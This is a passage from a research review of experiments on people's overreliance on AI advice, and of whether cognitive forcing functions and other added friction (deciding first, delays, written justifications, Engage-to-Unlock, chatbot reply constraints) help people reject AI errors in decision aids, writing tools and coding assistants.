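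Google is also right to be cautious about showing numerical confidence and to tell teams to test it. Its preference for showing several possible answers is plausible but has little direct support here. The nearest evidence is on two-sided explanations, which had slightly encouraging results in one experiment but not in another.

Apple's guideline on attributions needs to distinguish the reason for a recommendation, such as "Because you've read mysteries", from evidence for a claim, such as a link to a medical page. The experiments support showing evidence when it is accurate and people read it. Since most people don't open links, designers should probably put the relevant passage next to the claim. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that the best way to present sources is still unclear, and that most studies have used general-knowledge questions instead of the personal ones people ask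 chatbots. A team that adds sources should test them on its own users' questions and include some wrong answers.

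## Do forcing functions reduce overreliance on decision aids?

Cognitive forcing functions can reduce overreliance on decision aids, but they rarely make people's decisions more accurate overall. In the best-known experiment, people caught more of an AI's errors when they had to stop and think, but they also seem to have rejected more of its correct answers.

Explanations and sources help only people who read them, and many don't. A forcing function is meant to solve this by changing when or how advice appears, for instance by making people give their own answer before they see the AI's.

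### An idea from medical diagnosis

The idea comes from efforts to reduce diagnostic errors and rests on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast and automatic, and relies on familiar patterns and rules of thumb. System 2 is slow and deliberate. A dermatologist uses System 1 to recognise a rash at a glance and System 2 to work through the possible causes.

Doctors need both fast and slow thinking. According to *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, radiologists could detect abnormalities with about 70% accuracy after seeing an image for a fifth of a second. In the paper's account of diagnosis, fast thinking suggests a possible answer and slow thinking verifies it. A doctor who skips verification may miss a mistake that they know enough to catch.

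A forcing function takes effect while the doctor is deciding, unlike warnings about such mistakes in medical school. It might be a checklist, a pause called a diagnostic time-out, or a rule that the doctor must exclude an alternative. For example, a doctor who suspects indigestion in a patient with chest pain might have to rule out a heart attack before recording the diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied this idea to AI advice. They argue that people rarely evaluate each suggestion and its explanation, and instead form and follow a general rule, such as "this program is usually right". The mere presence of an explanation can then strengthen the rule.

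The medical evidence is less encouraging than the theory. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which forcing functions improved diagnosis more than education did. But *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* finds no strong evidence yet that alerting doctors to error-prone situations and giving them tools against bias reduces their errors. Forcing functions such as time-outs also can't supply knowledge a doctor lacks, and another review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, concludes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as biases do.

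### The food experiment

Buçinca and colleagues analysed the answers of 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They chose the ingredient to remove from a list of about ten, then its replacement from another list of about ten. Someone guessing at random would pick the right ingredient to remove 10% of the time and get both choices right 1% of the time.

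A simulated AI made suggestions and was wrong on a quarter of the scored questions. Its errors all worked the same way. It failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, so it suggested replacing the second highest, which didn't need replacing. The researchers compared six versions of the interface:

- **No AI:** people saw only the photograph and the two lists.
- **Explanation:** the AI's suggestion appeared at once, with the ingredients it had recognised and four possible replacements, each with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour.
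- **Uncertainty:** this was the same as the explanation version, but the AI also gave its confidence as a percentage when it was unsure.
- **On demand:** the suggestion and explanation stayed hidden until the person clicked a button.
- **Decide first:** people answered without help, then saw the suggestion and explanation and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion and explanation appeared after 30 seconds.

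The last three are the forcing functions. Each participant used two versions and answered 12 scored questions in each, and the AI got three of each 12 wrong. Some participants used one of three exploratory designs as their other version. The task took about 15 minutes and paid $2.50, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each batch, so most people had little financial reason to check carefully.

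| | No AI | Explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI right (rough estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Agreed with the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Got both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
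| Agreed with both of the AI's choices, AI wrong | – | 30% | 26% |

The "Explanations" column combines the two designs that showed the suggestion at once.

On questions that the AI got wrong, people without AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time, but people who saw its suggestion and explanation did so only 8% of the time. Forcing functions raised accuracy with AI to 27%, recovering 19 of the 41 percentage points lost, and reduced overreliance on the AI's choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%. Both improvements were statistically significant, but people still did much worse on these questions than people without AI.

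### Why the total score stayed the same

The results when the AI was right are missing from the published averages, but a rough calculation can recover them. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, so with explanations:

56 = 0.75 × (score when the AI was right) + 0.25 × 8

The missing score, accuracy when the AI was right, is about 72% with explanations and, by the same calculation, about 67% with forcing. Only one ingredient was correct, so every correct answer in these cases agreed with the AI. Underreliance was therefore about 28% with explanations and 33% with forcing.

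Forcing seems to have made people more discerning as well as more suspicious, since agreement fell by 16 points when the AI was wrong and by only about five when it was right. But the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so in every 100 questions, people with forcing got about five more right where the AI was wrong and about four fewer right where it was correct. If the AI had been wrong on only one question in 20, the same rates would have produced a gain of about one and a loss of nearly five. The estimated loss could be mostly chance, because the overall averages have standard errors of about two points each.

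Forcing functions helped less with the full decision. On questions the AI got wrong, people got both choices right 9% of the time with forcing functions and 3% with explanations, but the fall in overreliance from 30% to 26% was not significant. Part of the reason is that when someone followed the AI in choosing the wrong ingredient but then chose a different replacement, the researchers counted the full decision as a human error instead of overreliance.

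The two choices also required different knowledge. A person could catch the AI's mistake about the ingredient by comparing its list with the photograph and noticing, for example, a large helping of rice that the list didn't mention. Choosing the best replacement meant balancing carbohydrates against flavour, and the AI's figures were for replacing the wrong ingredient. Among answers that removed the right ingredient, roughly a third also had the best replacement, whether people had no AI (18 out of 49), explanations (3 out of 8) or forcing (9 out of 27). Almost all the benefit of forcing therefore came from the choice of which ingredient to remove, which people could check against the photograph.

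Vasconcelos and colleagues, who studied how the effort of checking affects overreliance, suggest that forcing functions may have worked by making the task harder. Participants' ratings give this little support, since they rated the task's difficulty at 2.84 out of 5 with forcing and 2.86 with explanations. It seems more likely that forcing gave people a moment with little to do except look at the meal. Some people in the on-demand group may also have avoided a wrong suggestion by never opening it.

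The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show which one a designer should choose. The on-demand version is the easiest to reconcile with existing guidelines. Microsoft's G7 recommends making AI services easy to call up when people need them. A team could follow it by providing a single button that shows the AI's answer, and keep the answer hidden until someone asks for it.

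### How much people disliked it

Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between how well an interface works and how acceptable people find it. Buçinca says in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM) that participants disliked the interventions.

The average ratings show a milder reaction. On five-point scales, people rated their trust in the AI's suggestions at 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 with explanations, and their wish to use the system frequently at 3.62 and 3.78. Neither difference was significant. They rated the forcing versions significantly more complex than the explanation versions (2.95 compared with 2.64), but they gave the version with no AI an even higher complexity rating (3.19), although it had the simplest screen. The complexity ratings probably reflected how hard it was to find an answer as much as how complicated the interface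 was.

The stronger evidence for a trade-off comes from correlations. People who trusted a system more, or wanted to use it more, did worse when its advice was wrong. People who found the task more difficult were better at finding the right ingredient when the advice was wrong. These correlations don't prove that an unpleasant interface makes people careful, since someone who trusts an AI for any reason will tend to accept its wrong advice. But they are another reason not to choose a design by asking people how much they trust it.

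### Who benefited

The researchers also examined whether forcing functions helped some people more than others. They used four questions to measure Need for Cognition, a personality trait reflecting how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, then split the participants into two groups at the median score.

| Results when the AI was wrong | High Need for Cognition: explanations | High: forcing | Low Need for Cognition: explanations | Low: forcing |
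|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Agreed with the AI's ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Got both choices right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

When the AI's suggestions came with explanations, people who enjoy thinking agreed with its wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for people who enjoy thinking less. The second group didn't find the right ingredient any more often, because they more often chose a wrong ingredient of their own.

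Forcing functions significantly improved all three results for people high in Need for Cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking. For the rest, only the improvement in finding the right ingredient was significant. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing functions could widen the gap between the two groups, since the first group already did better at the task.

The concern is reasonable, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The researchers analysed the two groups separately, and an effect that is significant in one group but not the other may still be about the same size in both. Forcing improved people's success at finding the right ingredient by nearly the same amount in both groups, 21 points in the high group and 17 in the low group. The gains differed more for the full decision, at nine points in the high group and three in the low group.

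Forcing functions most benefited people high in Need for Cognition, but they also lowered that group's trust from 3.89 to 3.56 and willingness to use the system from 3.75 to 3.44. Among people low in Need for Cognition, trust didn't change, and willingness rose slightly but not significantly. Later researchers have used Need for Cognition to help adapt support to the individual, as in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*.

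### Does it help to decide first?

Officials in Catalonia use a program called RisCanvi to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. It shows its assessment first, and an official confirms or modifies it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials disagree with the program only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five of the people it classifies as high risk go on to reoffend.

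An earlier experiment gave some reason to ask people for their own judgment first. Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) asked people to estimate the probability that defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Agudo and colleagues report that the most accurate participants were those who made an estimate before seeing the algorithm's and could then revise it. But the improvement was only marginal, according to Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) in *Who Goes First?*.

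Agudo and colleagues used a fictitious AI to test the order in which people make a judgment and see the AI's assessment. In their first experiment, 150 people read witness statements about three crimes and rated the probability that each defendant was guilty as high, medium or low. One group judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, and the other judged it afterwards. In the last case, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements.

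In the last case, 66% of the people who judged first were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the wrong assessment. The people who judged first then saw the assessment too and had to confirm or modify it. Only 43% of them were right after this step, not significantly more than the 34% in the other group who were right after the same step. At least 17 of the 49 people who had started with the right answer abandoned it.

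Of the 74 people who made their own judgment first, ten ended up with the AI's wrong answer and 32 with "medium". A count of accepted errors would include only the ten. But a prisoner can still be denied parole if a mistaken program moves an official from "low risk" to "medium risk", so for graded judgments it is better to measure how far people move than whether they accept the AI's answer.

A second experiment, with 260 people and nine clearer cases, had much the same result. Deciding before seeing the AI's assessment improved people's initial answers but not their final ones. When the statements suggested innocence and the AI's assessment suggested guilt, people who hadn't yet seen the assessment gave an average guilt rating of 18 out of 100, compared with 28 for people who had. After both groups had seen the assessment, about 30% of each group correctly judged all three cases in which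 the AI's advice was wrong.

A similar effect may have occurred in the food experiment. People in the decide-first group initially answered without the AI, so if they had all kept their first answers, they should have scored about the same as people with no AI, who were right on 49% of the questions the AI got wrong. But the three forcing groups averaged 27% on those questions and did not differ significantly from one another, so many people in the decide-first group probably gave up a right answer.

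Experts are less likely to change their answers in response to AI advice. Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look at X-rays of 40 dogs and decide which of 33 possible findings were present in each. Eleven saw the AI's assessment along with the X-ray, and eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis. Those eight changed 70 of their 10,560 decisions, and kept their own answer in about 95% of cases where they had disagreed with the AI.

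On the findings with the most reliable answer key, the radiologists who decided first accepted 34% of the AI's wrong outputs, compared with 38% for the other group. They also rejected 6% of its right outputs, compared with 4%. Across all findings, accuracy was 90% for the radiologists who decided first, 91% for the other group and 94% for the AI alone. These differences are small, and with 19 participants they could easily be due to chance.

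The radiologists who decided first were usually wrong when they overruled the AI. Their final diagnoses differed from the AI's in 11% of cases, and their accuracy was four points lower than the AI's. Schoeffer's formula for how far a person improves on an AI implies that the radiologists rejected about seven or eight correct outputs and three or four wrong ones in every 100 cases. The answer key was the majority opinion of 10 to 13 other radiologists, who often disagreed, so some of these apparent mistakes may have been defensible.

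The order mattered least for findings that needed immediate care, where errors are most serious. When the AI flagged one of these, radiologists in the two groups reported it about equally often (67% for those who saw the AI at once, 65% for those who decided first). For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists put more of their own effort into the urgent findings. If so, a forcing function adds little when people are already thinking hard.

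### Does it help to wait?

A delay might work because people need time to move away from the first answer they see. Psychologists call the pull of that answer anchoring. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) draws on a theory that people adjust too little because adjusting further takes time, and proposes giving them more time when they work with AI.

Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, found that people judged an algorithm's accuracy better when it responded more slowly. They point out that a fast response makes sense for a word processor, but perhaps not for a program that helps someone decide on parole. Usability teams usually count waiting as a loss of efficiency, but this finding suggests that some waiting is useful.

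But people may also interpret a slow response as a sign of a bad program. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic but not human predictions* (2020) explains that people expect prediction to be difficult for other people but easy for algorithms, so they see a slow response as a sign of careful work only when it comes from a person.

This complicates the result for the wait version in the food experiment. The message claimed that the AI was processing the image, so people may have agreed with the AI less because it seemed to be struggling, whether or not they used the 30 seconds to think. Lower trust would make them reject right suggestions along with wrong ones. An experiment could separate the two explanations by pairing the same delay with different messages, such as one saying the AI is working and one asking the person to study the photograph.

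A delay can also happen without anyone designing it as friction. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support for medical emergencies, the AI's recommendation appeared only at the end of a narrated case. Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, and noted that these often arrived after they had made an initial decision. Several said that a mismatch between the two prompted them to reflect. Participants also ranked the version with recommendations as more effective than having no AI support, so late advice can still be welcome. But an emergency limits how long advice can be delayed. In two cases with a correct recommendation, the participant ran out of time before making a decision.

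### Newer designs and tests

A more recent approach is to give people only part of an explanation, so that they have to work out the rest. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), Sander de Jong and colleagues tested this with 264 people finding the shortest path through a network and 210 correcting spelling and grammar. They report that partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions. *AI Watchdog* (2026), however, cites the same research as evidence that partial explanations reduce overreliance less than full ones. Both could be true if partial explanations are better than none and full ones are better still. That would fit the maze experiments, since hiding half of the AI's path might make people think but could also hide where it crosses a wall.

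Forcing functions may increase overreliance in some settings. *Who Does What?*, which examines the roles people give to language models in decisions, cites research suggesting that forcing functions can make automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among doctors. A doctor who has to dismiss the same prompt 40 times a day will probably learn to dismiss it without thinking. The food experiment lasted only 15 minutes, which is too short to reveal this effect.

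Researchers have also begun to test forcing functions in AI-assisted writing, as in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), and in chat. *AI Watchdog*, a chat study, found no detectable benefit from adding a forcing function to a warning.

Most of these designs assume that people should end up with an answer, even when it would be best to admit they don't know. In one study, with 876 people, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who automatically received AI advice suspended judgment about 33 percentage points less often than people without it, and their accuracy was about 20 points lower. Raising the stakes reduced the loss of accuracy to about 13 points but did not make people significantly more willing to suspend judgment.

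The study's results suggest a weakness in asking people to decide first, although it didn't test a forcing function. People who must commit to an answer before seeing the AI's lose the chance to say they are unsure. Among the veterinary radiologists, those who decided first were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, even though that is when a second opinion would be most useful. Agudo and colleagues recommend that a person judge first, that the AI then give a second opinion, and that another person or a committee settle any disagreement. This would be slow and expensive for routine decisions, but the person the AI has just contradicted wouldn't have to work out alone which answer is wrong.

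## Does added friction work with generative AI?

Friction can help people reject errors in AI-generated text, but clear successes are rare. In the best result so far, students accepted fewer flawed writing suggestions when they had to justify each decision, and still accepted the good ones. Other designs made people work harder, remember more or write more of the text themselves. These effects may be worth having, but they don't show that people caught more mistakes.

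### Why text is harder to accept or reject

The AI in the 2021 food experiment made one suggestion at a time, and each was right or wrong. A generated report or plan contains many claims, most of which may be correct. Suppose a draft makes 20 factual claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Discarding every draft with an error would waste a lot of correct text, so the reader needs to find the wrong claims, which takes longer as the draft grows.

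Since people can also keep or reword only part of an output, *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's replies and measured how much it influenced the user's final text. This method works for factual errors, but other flaws can't be checked against a known correct answer. For example, an essay plan can be accurate and still omit the most important argument.

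Finally, users decide what to ask, so they can often get around an obstacle by rephrasing the request. A conversation also has no single moment of decision at which to apply a forcing function, because people may adopt the chatbot's view of a problem several turns before they copy any of its output.

### Writing an answer first

In an early test at IBM, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, 2025) asked 34 employees to answer questions about company policy. The answers were meant as training data for a customer support chatbot. For each of eight questions, employees had a policy document and an AI-generated answer they could use, edit or ignore. Four of the AI's answers were hallucinations that sounded relevant but had no basis in the document.

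Each person worked with one of three forcing functions, which appeared in half of their tasks. Some had to write their own answer before seeing the AI's. Others had to read the policy document before seeing the rest of the task. For the third group, the program highlighted passages in the document that resembled the AI's answer.

Hallucinations lowered the quality score of people's answers from 5.8 to 4.3. The score was based on six yes-or-no questions about accuracy, completeness and faithfulness to the document. None of the forcing functions significantly reduced the drop.

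However, the experiment was a weak test because there was little overreliance to reduce. People used the AI's text in 92% of the tasks where it was right and only 13% of those where it was hallucinated (about 18 of 136). The instructions told them to check the AI's text against the documents, which averaged only 555 words.

Those few cases still show how people rely on text. When the AI wrongly said that employees could use the corporate credit card for a personal hotel booking, one person kept that sentence and added the correct rule, to use a personal card, so the answer contradicted itself. Another person, who had to answer first, wrote that they didn't have the information, then replaced this with a version of the AI's hallucinated answer. Human judges were needed to measure this influence because in 45 of the 142 tasks where people used the AI's text, they hadn't pressed the copy button.

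The highlighting may have failed simply because it marked passages that resembled the AI's answer, whether or not they supported it. One participant complained that it nearly always missed the part of the document with the right answer.

Ashktorab and colleagues also warn of a side effect. On tasks without the forcing function, people in the answer-first group used the AI's text 61% of the time, compared with 42% in the highlighting group, possibly to make up for the extra effort in the other tasks. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it is a good reason to measure reliance on tasks without friction too.

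### Questioning the AI's plan

Many AI tools now show an execution plan, a list of the steps they propose to take. A plan can be quicker to check than the finished work. If an AI plans to summarise only the positive reviews of a product, for instance, the user can object without reading the summary.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on such plans with 214 people in Britain and the United States. Each person reviewed the AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, including an analysis of product reviews and a summary of a news article. Three of the plans had a planted flaw (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps) that carried over into the draft.

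After a first look, the control group only clicked "Proceed". A second group had to choose at least one step and identify what the AI had assumed. A third had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. The fourth group did both tasks. Everyone then wrote feedback, and the researchers counted people as overreliant if they accepted a flawed plan or draft.

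Overreliance was lowest with the question about assumptions and highest with the what-if question, a significant difference. But neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the raw results don't establish that either question is better than none. Dropouts also left the groups uneven, with 45 people in the assumptions group and 60 in the control group. If the people who dropped out were those least willing to check, the assumptions question will look more effective than it is.

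A second analysis, which adjusted for the task and for people's traits, makes the result harder to interpret. It exactly reversed the order of the four groups by accuracy, and the assumptions group now did significantly worse than the control group. People also appeared to judge flawed drafts more accurately than sound ones, the opposite of the raw results. Adjusting for a few traits rarely causes such complete reversals. Both would make sense if the statistical model had predicted wrong answers instead of right ones, and the second analysis would then favour the assumptions question over no friction. Until that is settled, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

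Separate interviews with 12 people suggest how the questions might help. Five had gone to the draft first and paid less attention to the plan. The questions led people to return to the plan, and often to the source documents. While looking for assumptions, one person noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information that wasn't in the source. Six of the 12 preferred the assumptions question and four preferred the what-if question, which some found tiring or intrusive.

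### Justifying each decision

The clearest success comes from a data science course at an American university. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, had students write a short research proposal, then gave each student eight AI suggestions for improving it. The researchers had instructed the model, GPT-4.1, to make four sound and four flawed. The flawed ones proposed a made-up or misapplied theory with invented references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical interpretation of possible results, and a structure unsuited to a proposal.

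All the students saw a note that AI content can include mistakes. One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion, and the other group of 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

| | Decision only | Decision and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted all eight suggestions | 31% | 16% |

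Overreliance fell by 24 percentage points, and it fell for all four kinds of flaw. Students also accepted slightly more sound suggestions, so underreliance didn't rise. That increase could be chance, but the result suggests that writing reasons didn't just make students suspicious of everything. It also means that the benefit wouldn't become a loss if the AI made fewer mistakes, whereas in the food experiment it might have.

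A third group started with a choice to accept all the suggestions, some or none, as in many commercial writing tools. In that group, 32% accepted everything, almost the same as the 31% who did so when they had to decide on each suggestion separately. Extra clicks therefore seem to have made little difference by themselves. (A technical fault prevented the researchers from comparing which suggestions this group chose.)

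Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, the median time for all eight decisions was about five minutes for those who wrote reasons and two minutes for those who didn't. On average, students who wrote reasons accepted about one fewer flawed suggestion out of four. Three extra minutes is reasonable for removing an invented theory from a research proposal, but it would be a long time to spend improving an adjective.

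Many of the reasons students gave were shallow. Those who accepted flawed suggestions often wrote something like "worth adding", or repeated the benefit the AI had promised. Some who rejected them gave the same reason every time ("Not really necessary"). A student can therefore reject an error without understanding it. Tao and colleagues can't say exactly why the requirement worked. Much of the benefit may have come from students stopping at each suggestion long enough to read it.

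The setting was also favourable. Students were judging changes to proposals they had just written, so they knew what the text was supposed to do. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may not know enough to give a reason. Half of the suggestions were also flawed, and people who see errors only occasionally might soon start writing "looks good" without reading the suggestions.

### Unlocking the AI by starting the work

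Another approach is to delay the AI's help until people have done some thinking. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Thinks First?*, a study led from Google DeepMind in which 398 people wrote a short essay on the four-day working week. One group had no AI and another had an ordinary chatbot. A third used Engage-to-Unlock, in which the AI acted only as a tutor until a language model judged that the person's draft contained a position and at least one supporting argument. The AI would then write text for them.

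Engage-to-Unlock makes people wait as well as think, so the researchers added a fourth group to separate the two effects. Each person in this group was matched to someone in the Engage-to-Unlock group and was scheduled to get the full chatbot after the same delay, regardless of what they had written.

People then judged eight AI-written passages about the same source material, this time without AI help. Half of the passages misreported the evidence or drew conclusions it didn't support.

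| | No AI | Ordinary chatbot | Engage-to-Unlock | Matched delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of essay copied from the AI | – | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Minutes spent writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Minutes spent judging passages | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Flawed passages caught (calculated) | 45% | 49% | 49% | 53% |

Engage-to-Unlock users copied much less of their essays from the AI than users of the ordinary chatbot did. The matched delay had the same effect, however, so the requirement to engage may have added nothing here. Of the 98 people who gained access to AI writing, only 46 then asked for any.

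The design didn't make people better at finding errors. People in every group missed about half of the flawed passages (last row of the table, derived from the published figures). Overall accuracy, which includes the sound passages, also didn't differ significantly. When Engage-to-Unlock users did catch a flaw, they correctly said whether it lay in the evidence or the reasoning 90% of the time, compared with 78% for ordinary chatbot users.

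Engage-to-Unlock users were also about five minutes faster at judging the passages, which made up for the extra time they had spent writing. Su and colleagues suggest that early engagement gave them an understanding of the subject they could use later. But writing the whole essay without AI should have given people at least as much understanding, and that group took 21 minutes to judge the passages. Perhaps some Engage-to-Unlock users were ready to finish after a longer writing task, although people in the matched-delay group had written for as long and were slower.

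The matched comparison is also less exact than intended. Su's team recruited that group later, and 34 of its 94 members never got the full chatbot before submitting their essays, 14 of them because of a software fault.

### Adding friction to every reply

Designers can also add friction to each exchange with a chatbot. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) compared six ways of doing this. Each of the 24 participants wrote eight short paragraphs, one with each kind of friction, one with ordinary ChatGPT and one without AI. Participants rated how much each paragraph felt like their own on a five-point scale, and the paragraphs written with ordinary ChatGPT averaged 2.0.

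| Design | What it did | Rise in ownership rating |
|---|---|---|
| Elenchus | The chatbot replied only with questions | 2.25 |
| Think Multiplier | Prompts needed 20 words, and replies were about half as long as the prompt | 1.92 |
| Less is More | Each reply was one sentence | 1.38 |
| Timer Lockout | The reply was visible for 15 seconds at a time | 1.21 |
| User Echo | People drafted their own reply before seeing the chatbot's | 1.04 |
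| Hold Reveal | People had to hold down four keys to see the reply | 1.00 |

All six designs increased workload and time. A paragraph took just over three minutes with ChatGPT and roughly twice as long with Think Multiplier and Elenchus. For paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on familiar topics, every design took longer on average than writing without AI.

People later recalled 38% of what they had written with ChatGPT and 88% of what they had written alone. Most of the designs improved recall, and Elenchus did best, at about 78%. But Elenchus never supplied any text to use, so people may have remembered more just because they had written the paragraph themselves. User Echo, which most resembles deciding before seeing an AI's answer, caused the smallest rise in frustration but didn't improve recall.

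The writing tasks needed no outside facts, and Chen and Gero didn't measure whether people accepted errors. People can remember a false claim, so remembering a paragraph doesn't mean they checked it.

Some people found ways around the friction. To meet Think Multiplier's minimum length, one participant padded prompts with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. With Less is More, people broke a request into several smaller ones, asking first for a thesis, then for a claim, then for evidence. They may have been planning the paragraph sensibly, or just taking longer to get the AI to write it.

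### Friction that invites people to contribute

Catching errors may not be the aim when people are looking for ideas. A designer who asks an AI for app ideas loses little by considering a bad one. The greater risk is design fixation, settling on the AI's first ideas without exploring others.

In *Drag or Traction*, Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026) distinguish "protective" friction, which helps people decide whether to accept an output, from "generative" friction, which encourages them to make something from it. They gave six designers AI-generated ideas for products to help students, first as ordinary text and then in three deliberately imperfect forms: one with every second word missing, one that appeared slowly, a word at a time, and one in which the AI described its idea only as a cryptic metaphor.

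Several designers made good use of these obstacles, picking out keywords from the broken text and coming up with their own ideas while they waited. One read a metaphor about a labyrinth and thought of a game. Two others mostly found the friction a nuisance, including one who had copied the AI's ideas word for word when they came as ordinary text. Kocaballi and colleagues conclude that people who most need friction may be the least willing to accept it.

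With six participants, that is more a hypothesis than a finding. Everyone also saw the versions in the same order, so the designer who gave up on the metaphors may have been tired. The study can't serve as evidence about overreliance, and hiding every second word of a medical answer would be dangerous. It does show that a single measure of success won't suit every kind of friction. Friction could be useful to these designers if it led to more varied or original ideas, even if they rejected no errors.

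### Coding assistants and agents

Programmers can paste AI-generated code into a project in less than a second. In *Do Not Copy/Paste*, Olatunji, Djire and colleagues (2026) tried to slow this down by having the AI insert invisible characters into its code, which looks normal on the screen but fails to run when pasted. In a pilot with 18 people and two short Python tasks, those who got the altered code reported changing it much more than those who got normal code (4.0 compared with 1.0 out of 5 on the first task). They also rated their understanding higher (4.5 compared with 3.0), and frustration stayed low.

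These ratings are hard to interpret because people had to change the code to make it run. They also needed an average of 3.4 attempts, compared with 1.3 on the first task, and during some of those attempts they may have been looking for invisible characters instead of studying the program's logic. The barrier applies equally to good and bad code, and anyone can avoid it by retyping the code or asking for a clean copy. Olatunji and colleagues present it as a way to study the problem, not as a finished product, and say that using it without telling people would be deceptive.

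One of their alternatives is more promising for catching errors. It blocks people from inserting code until they have run or written a test. A failed test gives the programmer specific evidence of a mistake, unlike an invisible character. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (2024) describes exercises for beginners that make them work through a problem before or after they see the AI's solution. According to Ghosh and colleagues, the most effective of these guided learners step by step before revealing the code.

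Agents make the problem harder because they carry out many steps on their own, and people may stop keeping track. In *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026), software engineers' self-reported engagement declined as they worked through a task with a coding agent. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 65% of developers wanted an agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Those preferences show where developers would tolerate friction, but not whether they would catch mistakes, since people can approve a step without checking it.

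Giving people clearer information about an agent's work hasn't solved this either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. Ghosh's team had people work out the AI's assumptions themselves, which takes more effort and might have a different effect. An experiment could test this by giving one group the list and asking another to write it.

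### Did people's ratings match their behaviour?

The table below sorts the experiments by what changed when friction was added to AI use. It leaves out the study of designers, which was too small and open-ended to sort.

| Outcome | Designs that changed it | Designs with no clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer accepted errors | Written reasons for each decision | Forcing functions for policy answers; questions about AI plans |
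| Better judgment without AI | None | Engage-to-Unlock (equally accurate, but faster) |
| More reported effort, thinking or understanding | Engage-to-Unlock; the six chatbot designs; code that fails when pasted | Questions about AI plans |
| Slower work | Written reasons; the six chatbot designs | Engage-to-Unlock (slower writing, but the same total time) |

People's ratings were a poor guide to whether they caught more errors. In the experiment on plans, people rated the two questions together as more helpful than either one alone, but the combination didn't reduce overreliance any further. Engage-to-Unlock users reported more effort than people with the ordinary chatbot, and their longer writing time supports this, but they caught no more flawed passages.

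Low ratings don't prove that friction is working. Timer Lockout annoyed people partly because the reply vanished before they had finished reading it, which is unlikely to have helped them check it. Friction also doesn't always annoy people. Engage-to-Unlock users were no more frustrated than people using the ordinary chatbot and felt no less in control of their writing.

People may also be unable to report important lapses in their oversight. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 12 everyday AI users could describe times when they had stopped overseeing the AI properly, but they often hadn't noticed at the time. In a later experiment, the researchers gave 36 people an AI agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes made silent errors, and recorded where people looked, what they did and how the task turned out. Similar records in tests of friction could show whether someone who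 pauses for 30 seconds is reading the AI's draft or waiting for the button to appear.

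## When is friction worth its cost?

Friction is worthwhile when an AI is often wrong or its errors have serious consequences, and when the added step makes people reject bad output without also rejecting much good output. A step that works at first can stop working as people learn to click through it. Designers can partly avoid this by reserving friction for the riskiest decisions, but they have to predict which decisions those are.

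### The case for seamless design

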